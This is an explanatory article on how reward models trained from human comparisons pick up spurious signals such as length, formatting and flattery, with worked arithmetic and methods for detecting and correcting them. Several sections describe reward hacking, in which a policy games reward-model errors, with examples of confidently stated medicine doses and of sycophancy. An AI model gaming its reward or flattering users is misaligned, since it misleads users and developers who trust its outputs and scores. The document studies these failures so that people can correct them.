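# Human correction of reward models that learn spurious preference signals

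## How reward models learn from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers of AI assistants train it on human comparisons, then use its scores to train the language model that answers users. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is appealing because people can often recognise a helpful or tactful answer without being able to write a rule for one.

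A weakness of this method is that the comparisons don't record the raters' reasons. Raters may choose longer answers because those contain more of what they wanted to know, and a reward model that imitates their choices may end up rewarding length for its own sake. Length is then a spurious signal, meaning a feature that raises the score even though the people whose preferences the model should represent would not want to reward it if everything else were held fixed. Correcting a reward model means finding such signals, collecting human feedback that singles them out, and repairing the model or its data. Why these signals get in and why they are hard to see depends on how developers build and use the model.

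### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first take a language model that has only learned to continue text and fine-tune it on example questions and answers until it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the instruction-following model, now called the policy. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

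The middle step trains the reward model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking share a prompt and reuse the same responses. When the developers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt instead.

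### From comparisons to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives every item a hidden positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge picks a over b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(a), the result is

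P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person would choose either one. If one response scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that a person would choose it is 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 1 / 1.135, or 88%. A gap of 4 points gives 98%.

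Training looks for the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable. For a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and the optimiser minimises its average over all pairs. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the rejected response leads by 2 it is 2.13. The strength of the correction follows the same order, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has the size 1 − σ(gap), which is the probability that the model assigned to the wrong response. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore pull hardest on its weights.

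This loss doesn't account for why raters chose a response, so any feature that helps predict the label lowers it, whether or not raters cared about that feature. Suppose the responses in a set of pairs differ visibly only in that one has bullets, and the bulleted response won 70% of the time. The loss is then lowest when bullets add log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85, to the score. If raters actually chose those responses for their content, but the model hasn't picked up the difference in content, it scores them higher for their layout instead.

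Raters sometimes record how strongly they prefer a response, but developers usually discard this and keep only which response was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta's developers used preference strength by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss. This trained the reward model to score a response rated 5 further above one rated 2 than above one rated 4. Lambert reports that they dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale. Even with a margin, the label records how strongly a rater preferred a response but not why.

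The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the predicted preference nor the loss. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the added amount could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss on any training pair. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 1 for some tax advice therefore do not show that the poem is the better response. The sign of a score has no meaning on its own either. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, reports a score of −7.19 for the reply "I don't know", which can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

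### Why the score comes without reasons

Most reward models start life as language models. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds up an internal vector, the hidden state, at each one. Its last layer converts that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, some 50,000 of them, from which it predicts what comes next. To make a reward model, developers take this layer off and put on another that has a single output. The network reads the prompt and the response, and the new layer takes the hidden state h at the final token and computes a weighted sum:

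r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. In the 7-billion-parameter model just mentioned, h has about 4,000 coordinates. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss to adjust the new layer and usually the network underneath it. Lambert notes that developers normally go through the data only once, since further passes lead to overfitting.

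The model outputs only the total of this one sum, which combines everything the network has computed about a response, from its accuracy to its tone and layout. A correct but curt answer and a mistaken but friendly one can therefore get the same score. Looking at the individual terms helps little, because the coordinates have no labels and a single coordinate need not match any property that a person would name. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that comparing the scores of two responses shows which one the model ranks higher, but not which features produced the difference.

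A generative reward model writes a critique or a chain of reasoning before it gives its verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts this visible rationale as an advantage over black-box scorers, but the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict.

### Training the policy on the score

During reinforcement learning the policy π changes and the reward model stays fixed. The optimiser looks for the policy that maximises

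average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from those of the frozen copy, and β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point. Developers want such a brake because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it has seen human choices on a limited range of text. The score applies to the response as a whole, so the optimiser gets no direct indication of which sentence earned it.

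One can solve this objective on paper. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β).

A seemingly harmless quirk in a reward model might score one response 0.2 points above another that is equally good and that the starting model was equally likely to write. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the higher-scoring response is predicted to be preferred only 55% of the time. But with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the ideal policy writes it e² times as often as the other, or about seven times. Actual training stops short of this ideal, but a small scoring error can still become a conspicuous habit in an assistant this way.

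Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the score of each response in the Bradley-Terry loss. This leaves no separate reward model to inspect or repair, but the policy can still pick up the accidental patterns that a reward model could learn from the same pairs.

### Best-of-N selection and reward hacking

A reward model can also influence responses without any change to the policy. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. For example, if four drafts of a letter asking for a refund score 0.4, 1.9, −0.3 and 1.1, the user receives the second draft. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mentions other uses of reward models beyond RLHF, including filtering training data and automated red-teaming,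 in which a program searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. A fault in one reward model can therefore affect much more than a single training run.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of giving better responses. For example, a reward model might add a little for a confident tone, and the policy might often be unable to give the right dose of a medicine. At first, some of its responses express uncertainty and others state a dose confidently. The confident ones score higher, so training makes them more common. The average score rises although the doses are no more accurate, so a developer who watches only the score would think the training had succeeded.

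Fein and colleagues call reward hacking a potential source of language model behaviours including overconfidence, excessive length and sycophancy (agreeing with users because users like it). A policy can also learn such a habit from the example answers it imitated earlier, so the habit alone does not show that the reward model caused it.

Best-of-N selection can produce the same errors on a smaller scale. The reward model may give a draft of the refund letter the highest score because it is the longest, and a larger N makes such a draft more likely to appear. The KL penalty protects against these errors only partly, because it measures distance from the starting model, and a move towards padding can incur the same penalty as a move towards accuracy.

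### Where learned reward models remain in use

For some tasks, developers no longer need a learned reward. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code, and the result serves as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because the program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute, while a learned reward is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way, so learned rewards are still used for it.

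Recent training recipes combine checkable rewards with preference reward models. NVIDIA trained its open model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first on checkable tasks, then used RLHF in a separate stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. DeepSeek's R1, which popularised training on checkable rewards, also finished with a mixture that included preference reward models. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the supervised and preference-based training in R1's last stages was meant to improve its language skills.

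*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows the division of labour most clearly. Rule-based checkers handle logic, code and instruction-following, separate verifier models judge answers in science and engineering, and a generative reward model scores everything else by comparing each response with a fixed reference response. The developers added a length penalty to this last reward and set it to zero for responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also adjusts for length, and gives a bonus to good answers that are concise. Open-ended tasks can also be scored with a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. An LLM judge, a language model that replaces the human rater, marks each criterion, and the marks add up to a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

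Generative reward models are well established in current open training recipes, but opinions differ on how much safer they are. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, and predicts less reward hacking as a result. Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward model benchmarks. Both can be true, since a model can score lower on a benchmark and still behave better on unfamiliar text. Generative reward models also still rely partly on human choices. The preference data used to train the one for Nemotron 3 Nano included votes by users of Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous answers side by side.

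## When a learned preference signal is spurious

Whether a signal is spurious depends on how the reward model's score responds to a feature when everything else stays fixed, and on whether people would want that feature rewarded. A developer can measure the score's response using only the model and some text, but has to learn from people what they would want rewarded.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, express the ideal as counterfactual invariance. Let Z be an irrelevant feature, and let T(z) be the prompt and response as they would have been if Z had the value z. A reward model is invariant to Z if

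r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A model that scores a padded copy of an answer above the original breaks this equation. The bias strength is the average change in score over many responses. A bias strength of zero doesn't prove invariance, since padding could raise the scores of advice and lower the scores of code by the same amount.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) defines a shortcut as a feature that goes along with the preferred response in training but not in some other data, where the model ranks responses much less accurately. This definition and the counterfactual one usually pick out the same features, but only the counterfactual one covers a feature that goes along with the better response in every dataset anyone collects. If longer answers were better in all of those datasets, for example, accuracy would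 never fall, but a reward model that scored longer answers higher would still reward padding as soon as a policy produced some.

### Noise, unwelcome preferences and biases that raters would disown

Random rater errors, such as misclicks and lapses in concentration, do not by themselves create a spurious signal. Suppose random errors flip 10% of the labels. A response that raters would otherwise choose 90% of the time wins 82% of the time, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. Two equally good responses still split the votes evenly, so the errors do not add a bonus for any feature.

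In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat wrong labels, whether careless or malicious, as rare exceptions. They add a correction term to the score gap of each pair, with a penalty that keeps most of these terms at zero. They prove that this recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Errors from a habit that most raters share do not meet this condition, because they affect about the same fraction of the labels however large the dataset is.

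A habit shared by raters shifts their labels in one direction, and the reward model learns that shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a preference probability that moves from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this creates a reward difference of ln(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would write the favoured response 3.3 times as often as an equally good alternative.

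Developers can also dislike something that people want. If users enjoy emojis and the reward model is meant to represent those users, its bonus for emojis is accurate, and removing the bonus is a product decision. Preference data rarely show whether people want a feature or it just accompanies something else they want. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 votes from the Arena website and found lists in 38.8% of the preferred responses and 31.7% of the others. Voters may like lists, or they may prefer better-organised answers that happen to contain more of them.

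The hardest case is a bias that raters hold but would reject on reflection. People may choose an answer because it flatters them, then object once they notice. Wang and colleagues draw this as an arrow from the spurious feature to the label, bypassing the true reward. A reward model trained on such labels is faulty even though it accurately predicts its raters' choices. Wang and colleagues argue that a larger dataset does not remove the error and may make reward hacking worse.

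A bias in the raters themselves needs a different remedy from an accidental correlation. If raters chose longer answers only because those answers had better content, they will have no reason to choose the longer of two versions that differ only in padding. But if flattery itself swayed them, they may still choose the flattering version when nothing else differs. More such comparisons would then reinforce the bias, and developers would have to ask raters directly whether flattery should count.

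### When the same feature is a merit

Many features that reward models wrongly reward are sometimes worth rewarding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level differs between summaries and creative writing. A reward model therefore should not be completely invariant to length. A 600-word answer to a complicated tax question may deserve its score because the user needs all 600 words. The signal is spurious if the score also rises for words that add nothing the user wants. This can be hard to test cleanly because cutting a response to half its length usually removes content as well.

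Hedging is useful before a guess about the dose of a medicine but a nuisance before a statement of the boiling point of water. A comparison that varies only the hedging must therefore also hold fixed how well founded the claim is. Giving the same bonus to confident wording whatever the claim is spurious, and so is giving the same bonus to caution. People would want a bonus for caution only when the claim is shaky. To learn that rule, a reward model has to assess the claim, which is much harder than detecting the words "I'm not sure".

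Agreeing with the user can be correct. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which the user proposes the right answer but admits to being unsure. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response in 80% of the pairs and in front of the rejected response in the other 20%. The sentence was true in every pair, but if nothing else distinguished the responses, the loss would be lowest when the sentence added ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, to the score. A model that had learned only this would add the same amount when the user was wrong. An audit therefore has to include mistaken users to show that a reward model is sycophantic.

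### Why the labels cannot settle the matter

The central difficulty in correcting a reward model follows from three premises:

1. The preference labels are the only evidence in the training data about which features people value.
2. In the data, a wanted feature and an unwanted one occur together.
3. The loss depends only on the score gap within each pair, so any two reward functions that produce the same gaps have the same loss.

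It follows that the choice between those reward functions has to rest on information from outside the labels.

Take 100 pairs in which the better answer is always both correct and longer, and suppose raters choose it 95 times. Let the reward be

r = w_c · correct + w_l · longer,

where each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. The score gap in every pair is g = w_c + w_l, and the average loss is

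−0.95 · log σ(g) − 0.05 · log(1 − σ(g)).

This is lowest when σ(g) = 0.95, so g = ln 19, or about 2.94. Any weights w_c and w_l that add up to this value fit the data equally well. But different pairs make sharply different predictions when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one, because the gap is then w_c − w_l.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Average loss on the 100 pairs | Predicted chance that a rater picks the short correct answer over the long wrong one |
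|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | 0.199 | 95% |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.199 | 50% |
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.199 | 5% |
| −1.00 | 3.94 | 0.199 | 0.7% |

The reward function in the third row rewards only length, and the one in the last row even penalises correct answers. A held-out test set from the same source would not expose either of them, since all four functions rank its pairs identically. A larger sample from that source reduces the standard error of the estimated sum, from about 0.46 with 100 pairs to about 0.05 with 10,000, but does not show how the sum is split between the weights. Ten further comparisons in which the correct answer is the shorter one could largely settle the split.

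Training does arrive at a particular split. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical gradients and each ends at 1.47. If the network instead represents length twice as strongly as correctness, the length feature has the value 2 instead of 1. Its weight then grows twice as fast as the correctness weight and is multiplied by twice as much, so length supplies four fifths of the gap. The labels are the same in both cases, but the network can read off length more easily in the second.

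Real features seldom coincide perfectly. One of the conditions Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list for separating their effects is latent positivity, which means that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing. If some combinations are rare, enough data will separate the features in principle, but a finite dataset may contain too few of the informative pairs.

They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses are scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preference labels from a known formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then varied the correlation between the two features in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar test pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the features were negatively correlated fell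 from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem is not confined to extreme settings. Both features were desirable here, so the experiment shows credit being divided wrongly between two good features. The same mechanism gives credit to an unwanted feature.

### Can pretraining or a better method break the tie?

A reward model begins as a language model, not as two weights set to zero. It already contains a great deal of information about facts and good writing, which may favour a sensible solution. This is compatible with the argument, because pretraining is a source of information outside the labels, but nothing guarantees that it favours the solution people want.

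In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. They then scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma one ranked words about love and relationships higher. With about 77,000 training pairs, the difference narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

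More data helped. In a further series of runs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not obviously spurious. Still, the same labels produced different rewards, so the choice of base model affected preferences that the labels left undetermined.

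A stronger objection comes from proofs that the wanted features can be recovered. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two such results in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. One requires a surrogate, a measured stand-in for the unwanted feature, such as word count. The surrogate must vary, and its variation must show up in every spurious part of the hidden representation. The method can then recover the part that is statistically independent of the surrogate.

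This would not help with the 100-pair example. Correctness always came with length in those pairs, so a method that keeps only what is independent of length would discard both. The guarantee is useful when a developer can name the unwanted feature and the wanted features vary separately from it.

The other result relies on differences between raters and needs no surrogate. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the underlying features, that all raters respond to every feature that should count, and that no spurious feature influences all of them. Under these assumptions, the wanted features are the ones common to all raters. If one rater responds to features 1 to 4 and another to features 3 to 5, the method keeps 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method could not distinguish a spurious feature from a real one if every rater responded to it, so if all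 raters are susceptible to flattery, the method keeps flattery. Their experiments cover only the version with a surrogate.

Other guarantees also depend on extra information. Ye and colleagues prove a bound on their model's error under what they call mild assumptions, but a developer has to specify the shortcuts beforehand. The method of Bukharin and colleagues deals with wrong labels, not with features that coincide. In the 100 pairs, it could treat the five dissenting votes as errors, which would raise the sum of the two weights but would not determine how that sum is split between them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker conditions may be enough when the data come from several environments. A second dataset in which length and correctness do not always coincide would be an example. All of these supply the missing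 information, and none shows that one undifferentiated pool of labels is enough.

### Where the signals come from

Researchers found this problem in robotics before it became a concern for chat assistants. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on about 52,000 preference pairs. They generated the labels from a known true reward, so they could check what the models had missed. They call it causal confusion when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause.

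In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached from the front, where the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth shrinks along with the true distance. The reward model learned the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The reward model had ranked 97.6% of the test pairs correctly. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model ranked 92.8% correctly, but the resulting policy succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97% for a policy trained on the true reward.

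Tien and colleagues also found that irrelevant inputs, noisy preferences and missing information about the robot's surroundings could each make such errors worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the same problem to the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so an agent could learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.

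A mild imbalance in language data can lead a reward model to learn a spurious signal. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier measurements by Singhal and colleagues, in which raters chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. If length were the only clue, these shares would justify a bonus of 0.24 to 0.53 points for the longer response. The paper reports that reward models turn this modest tendency into a strong correlation between length and score.

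Very few preference pairs can be enough to bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback and removed every example that contained one kind of formatting, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which both responses had the same text but only the preferred one had the formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per format that also differed only in the formatting, so an unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

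| Share of biased pairs added | Formatted version preferred, bold text | Formatted version preferred, lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Their base dataset had 71,600 pairs before this filtering, so 0.70% amounts to at most about 500 pairs. So few were probably enough because they were the only direct evidence about the format. All other examples of it had been removed, so no remaining pair counted against a bonus. The small preference for bold text in the unmodified run suggests that deleting examples of a feature does not make a reward model neutral about it. These few pairs were deliberately clean contrasts, though, and the same number of ordinary pairs, which differ in many ways at once, might have had less effect.

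Some signals reflect how researchers assembled a dataset. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of two human preference datasets, with each pair appearing in 20 subsets. They measured memorisation as how much more probability a model gave to the human choice when the pair was in its training data than when it was not.

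In the first dataset, PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, and which model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models did especially badly on unseen pairs in which the rater had rejected a response from a generally favoured model. They seem to have learned to recognise the style of favoured models and treat it as a mark of quality. Few people would want one of two equally good answers to get a higher reward because of which model wrote it. The style is still a reasonable clue, since favoured models do tend to write answers that people prefer.

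In the second dataset, COMMUNITY, one model wrote all the responses to each prompt, so its identity could not serve as a clue. The reward models instead memorised the preferences of people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people were recruited in a second wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result.

In both datasets, the reward models also relied too heavily on length and on compliance with the request. They tended to favour the longer response in unseen pairs, and the PRISM pairs they could only memorise included some with very brief preferred answers, sometimes a single word. The evidence for sycophancy was weaker because the features that measured it contributed little overall. These findings are associations, not causal estimates, and each rests on only five held-out runs per pair. The main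 experiments used a model with about a billion parameters, but a scaled-down version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

Data collection can also create a correlation, because the same person often writes the prompt and judges the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. A reward model may then fail to separate what the question is about from what the person asking it values.

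They tested this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which one set of prompts came with judgements of helpfulness and another with judgements of harmlessness. Using an expanded version with synthetic labels, they had reward models judge each kind of prompt by the other standard. When each kind had been judged only by its own standard in training, all three model designs they tried scored just under 55%, close to guessing. Accuracy improved as they mixed prompt types and standards in the training data.

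### Who decides what is spurious

All these cases depend on whose wishes count. The raters who supply the labels may be the wrong people. Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually want to satisfy real users and rely on a small group of paid or recruited labellers to stand in for them. Raters can also regret their choices, as in the flattery case, so their labels are only evidence of what they themselves would want.

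Using an LLM judge to make the decision introduces that judge's biases. *From Constitutions to Control*, a 2026 paper on interpretable rewards, fits a reward model to choices that Google's Gemma model made when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The reward is a weighted combination of rubric items, so the weight on each item can be inspected. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The written instructions evidently did not keep this preference out of Gemma's choices.

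The paper's remedy is to constrain the signs of the weights. Behaviours that the developers consider desirable cannot receive a negative weight, and undesirable ones cannot receive a positive weight. Two items about political argument can take either sign. These constraints make the developers' decision visible, which is better than hiding it in the choice of raters. A fixed sign suits features that are nearly always bad, but it is too crude for length or hedging, because whether more of either is better depends on the question.

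In practice, developers decide whom a reward model represents, since they choose the raters, the instructions and the constraints. They should state that decision before they call a signal spurious, because different users can want opposite things. Suppose 30% of raters are medical experts who choose the technical version of an answer 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. The technical version wins 48% of all comparisons, so a single reward model scores it 0.08 points lower than the alternative. A model based only on the experts' choices would score it 2.20 points higher, and one based only on everyone else's would score it 0.85 points lower.

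## Measuring a suspected signal from scores alone

Suppose a developer has decided that a reward model should not reward flattery and wants to know whether it does. The model outputs only a score, but the developer can get one for any text. The developer can therefore measure how scores vary with flattery across existing responses, or add or remove flattery in a response and measure how much the score changes. Both tests need a feature that someone has already named, whereas automated search and RewardExplainer, the method of He and colleagues, propose features to test. Neither test requires access to the model's internals, which probes and sparse autoencoders need.

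### Regressing scores on labelled features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, worked with existing responses, the 160,800 preference pairs in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were target features, which a reward model trained on the dataset is supposed to learn. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which it might pick up by accident. They then fitted the regression

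r(t) = α_i + Σ β_τ · t(τ) + ε,

where t is one of the two texts in pair i, and t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α_i absorbs whatever the shared prompt contributes to both scores, and ε is the part of the score that the labels leave unexplained. The coefficient β_τ, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how much higher a text scores when it has the feature and all its other labels stay the same.

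They compared two versions of an open reward model with 435 million parameters. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained the earlier version on three datasets and the later one on the same three plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Scores spanned about 14 points in both versions, so the coefficients are roughly comparable. The added data seem to have had the intended effect, although the later model still scored eloquent text higher than plain text whose other labels were the same.

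Revel and colleagues also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It was 43% for the earlier version and 26% for the later one, though 8% of pairs went from the right order to the wrong one.

Some of these errors may not be the reward model's. When GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response on helpfulness or harmlessness, they agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. The human labels in the second group may be noisy, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may misjudge helpfulness in the same way. The labels showed no difference on either target feature in 73% of all pairs, so the evidence about those features comes mainly from the other 27%.

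### How a correlation can mislead

A regression can give a nonzero coefficient to a feature that has no effect on the reward model's scores. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for length, and that 80% of long responses are correct but only 30% of short ones. Long responses then score 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 point higher on average, so a regression on length alone gives length a coefficient of 1.

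Adding correctness to the regression brings the length coefficient down to 0 if the correctness labels are right. If the labeller mislabels a random 20% of responses, the length coefficient is 0.71 points and the correctness coefficient is only 0.98. A larger sample would not help, because the estimates converge to these values.

Both problems could affect Revel and colleagues' results. The eloquence imprint of 0.81 may partly reflect a trait that tends to accompany eloquent writing but isn't captured by any of the 19 labels. Revel and colleagues also acknowledge that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. To keep the regression stable, they dropped any feature for which the others explained more than 80% of the variance. This is standard practice, but when two features nearly always occur together and one is dropped, the effect estimated for the other includes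 both.

As a step towards a more direct test, they had another language model, Mistral 7B, change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs. The reward model's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. When the rewrite made a preferred response less positive, the odds that the reward model would newly misrank the pair were 1.13 times as high.

### Adding or removing the feature

A counterfactual pair removes the need to label everything else, because everything else is supposed to be the same in both versions. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the bias strength of a reward model R towards a feature A as

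R(A) = E[R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)],

where E is the average over prompts x and over counterfactual pairs of responses to each prompt. If adding flattery raises three scores by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the bias strength is 0.6.

One feature they tested was specific fabricated details in answers about events that never happened. In Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward model benchmark at the time, the bias strength was 2.52 ± 0.51. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 means the model predicts a 93% chance that a person would choose the fabricated version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, their LLM judge, chose it in only 15.6% of the pairs. They count a feature as a bias only if the reward model favours it and the judge does not.

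An average over all prompts can hide an effect that occurs with only some of them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested seven formatting features on 512 varied prompts and found that the Skywork model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, which people may well want in such guides.

Small effects take many pairs to detect. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, their average over n pairs has a standard error of 1.5 / √n. An effect of 0.2 would then need about 225 pairs to be two standard errors above zero. Even an effect this small is worth detecting, because training a policy on the score can greatly amplify it.

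The scale also differs between reward models, so a bias strength of 1 may be large in one and negligible in another. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the model's scores makes comparisons more meaningful.

### When the rewriter changes more than the feature

Developers usually ask a language model to write the counterfactual versions, and it rarely changes only what they asked for. When asked to remove flattery, the model may also shorten the response, correct its spelling or make its tone colder, so the score difference includes the effects of all these changes.

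Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy asked for minimal edits and avoided features that would require large ones. They also used three rewriters from different companies, because an effect found with all three is less likely to come from one rewriter's habits. This doesn't rule out effects from habits all three share, such as correcting typos.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a remedy that lets the rewriter make its unwanted changes to both versions. They have it remove the feature and then put it back, and they compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving the original out. For a response y that has the feature,

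effect = r(x, y with the feature removed and put back) − r(x, y with the feature removed).

If a response lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. The effect is the first rewrite's score minus the second's.

Suppose a flattering answer about a user's business plan scores 4.0. A rewriter takes the flattery out, and the new version scores 2.5. The naive estimate of flattery's effect is therefore 1.5. The rewriter then puts the flattery back, and this third version scores 3.1.

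| Version | Flattering? | Rewritten? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 4.0 |
| Flattery removed | No | Once | 2.5 |
| Flattery put back | Yes | Twice | 3.1 |

The corrected effect is 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6. The first and third versions both flatter the user, so the 0.9-point difference between them must come from something else, perhaps a remark about the user's market that the rewriter cut along with the compliments. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the uncorrected effect of 1.5 gives an 82% predicted chance that a person would choose the flattering version, while the corrected effect gives 65%. A single answer is weak evidence because the second set of compliments may differ from the first, so the method averages over many responses.

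Reber and colleagues prove that this average converges to the true effect under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter added exclamation marks whenever it added flattery, the corrected effect would include the reward for exclamation marks. The second is that the side changes contribute the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the feature. If a reward model rewarded flattery more in clumsy prose than in polished prose, the method would give the effect for polished prose, because the rewriter has polished both of the versions it compares. They describe these conditions as sufficient, so the method may still work when the conditions don't hold exactly.

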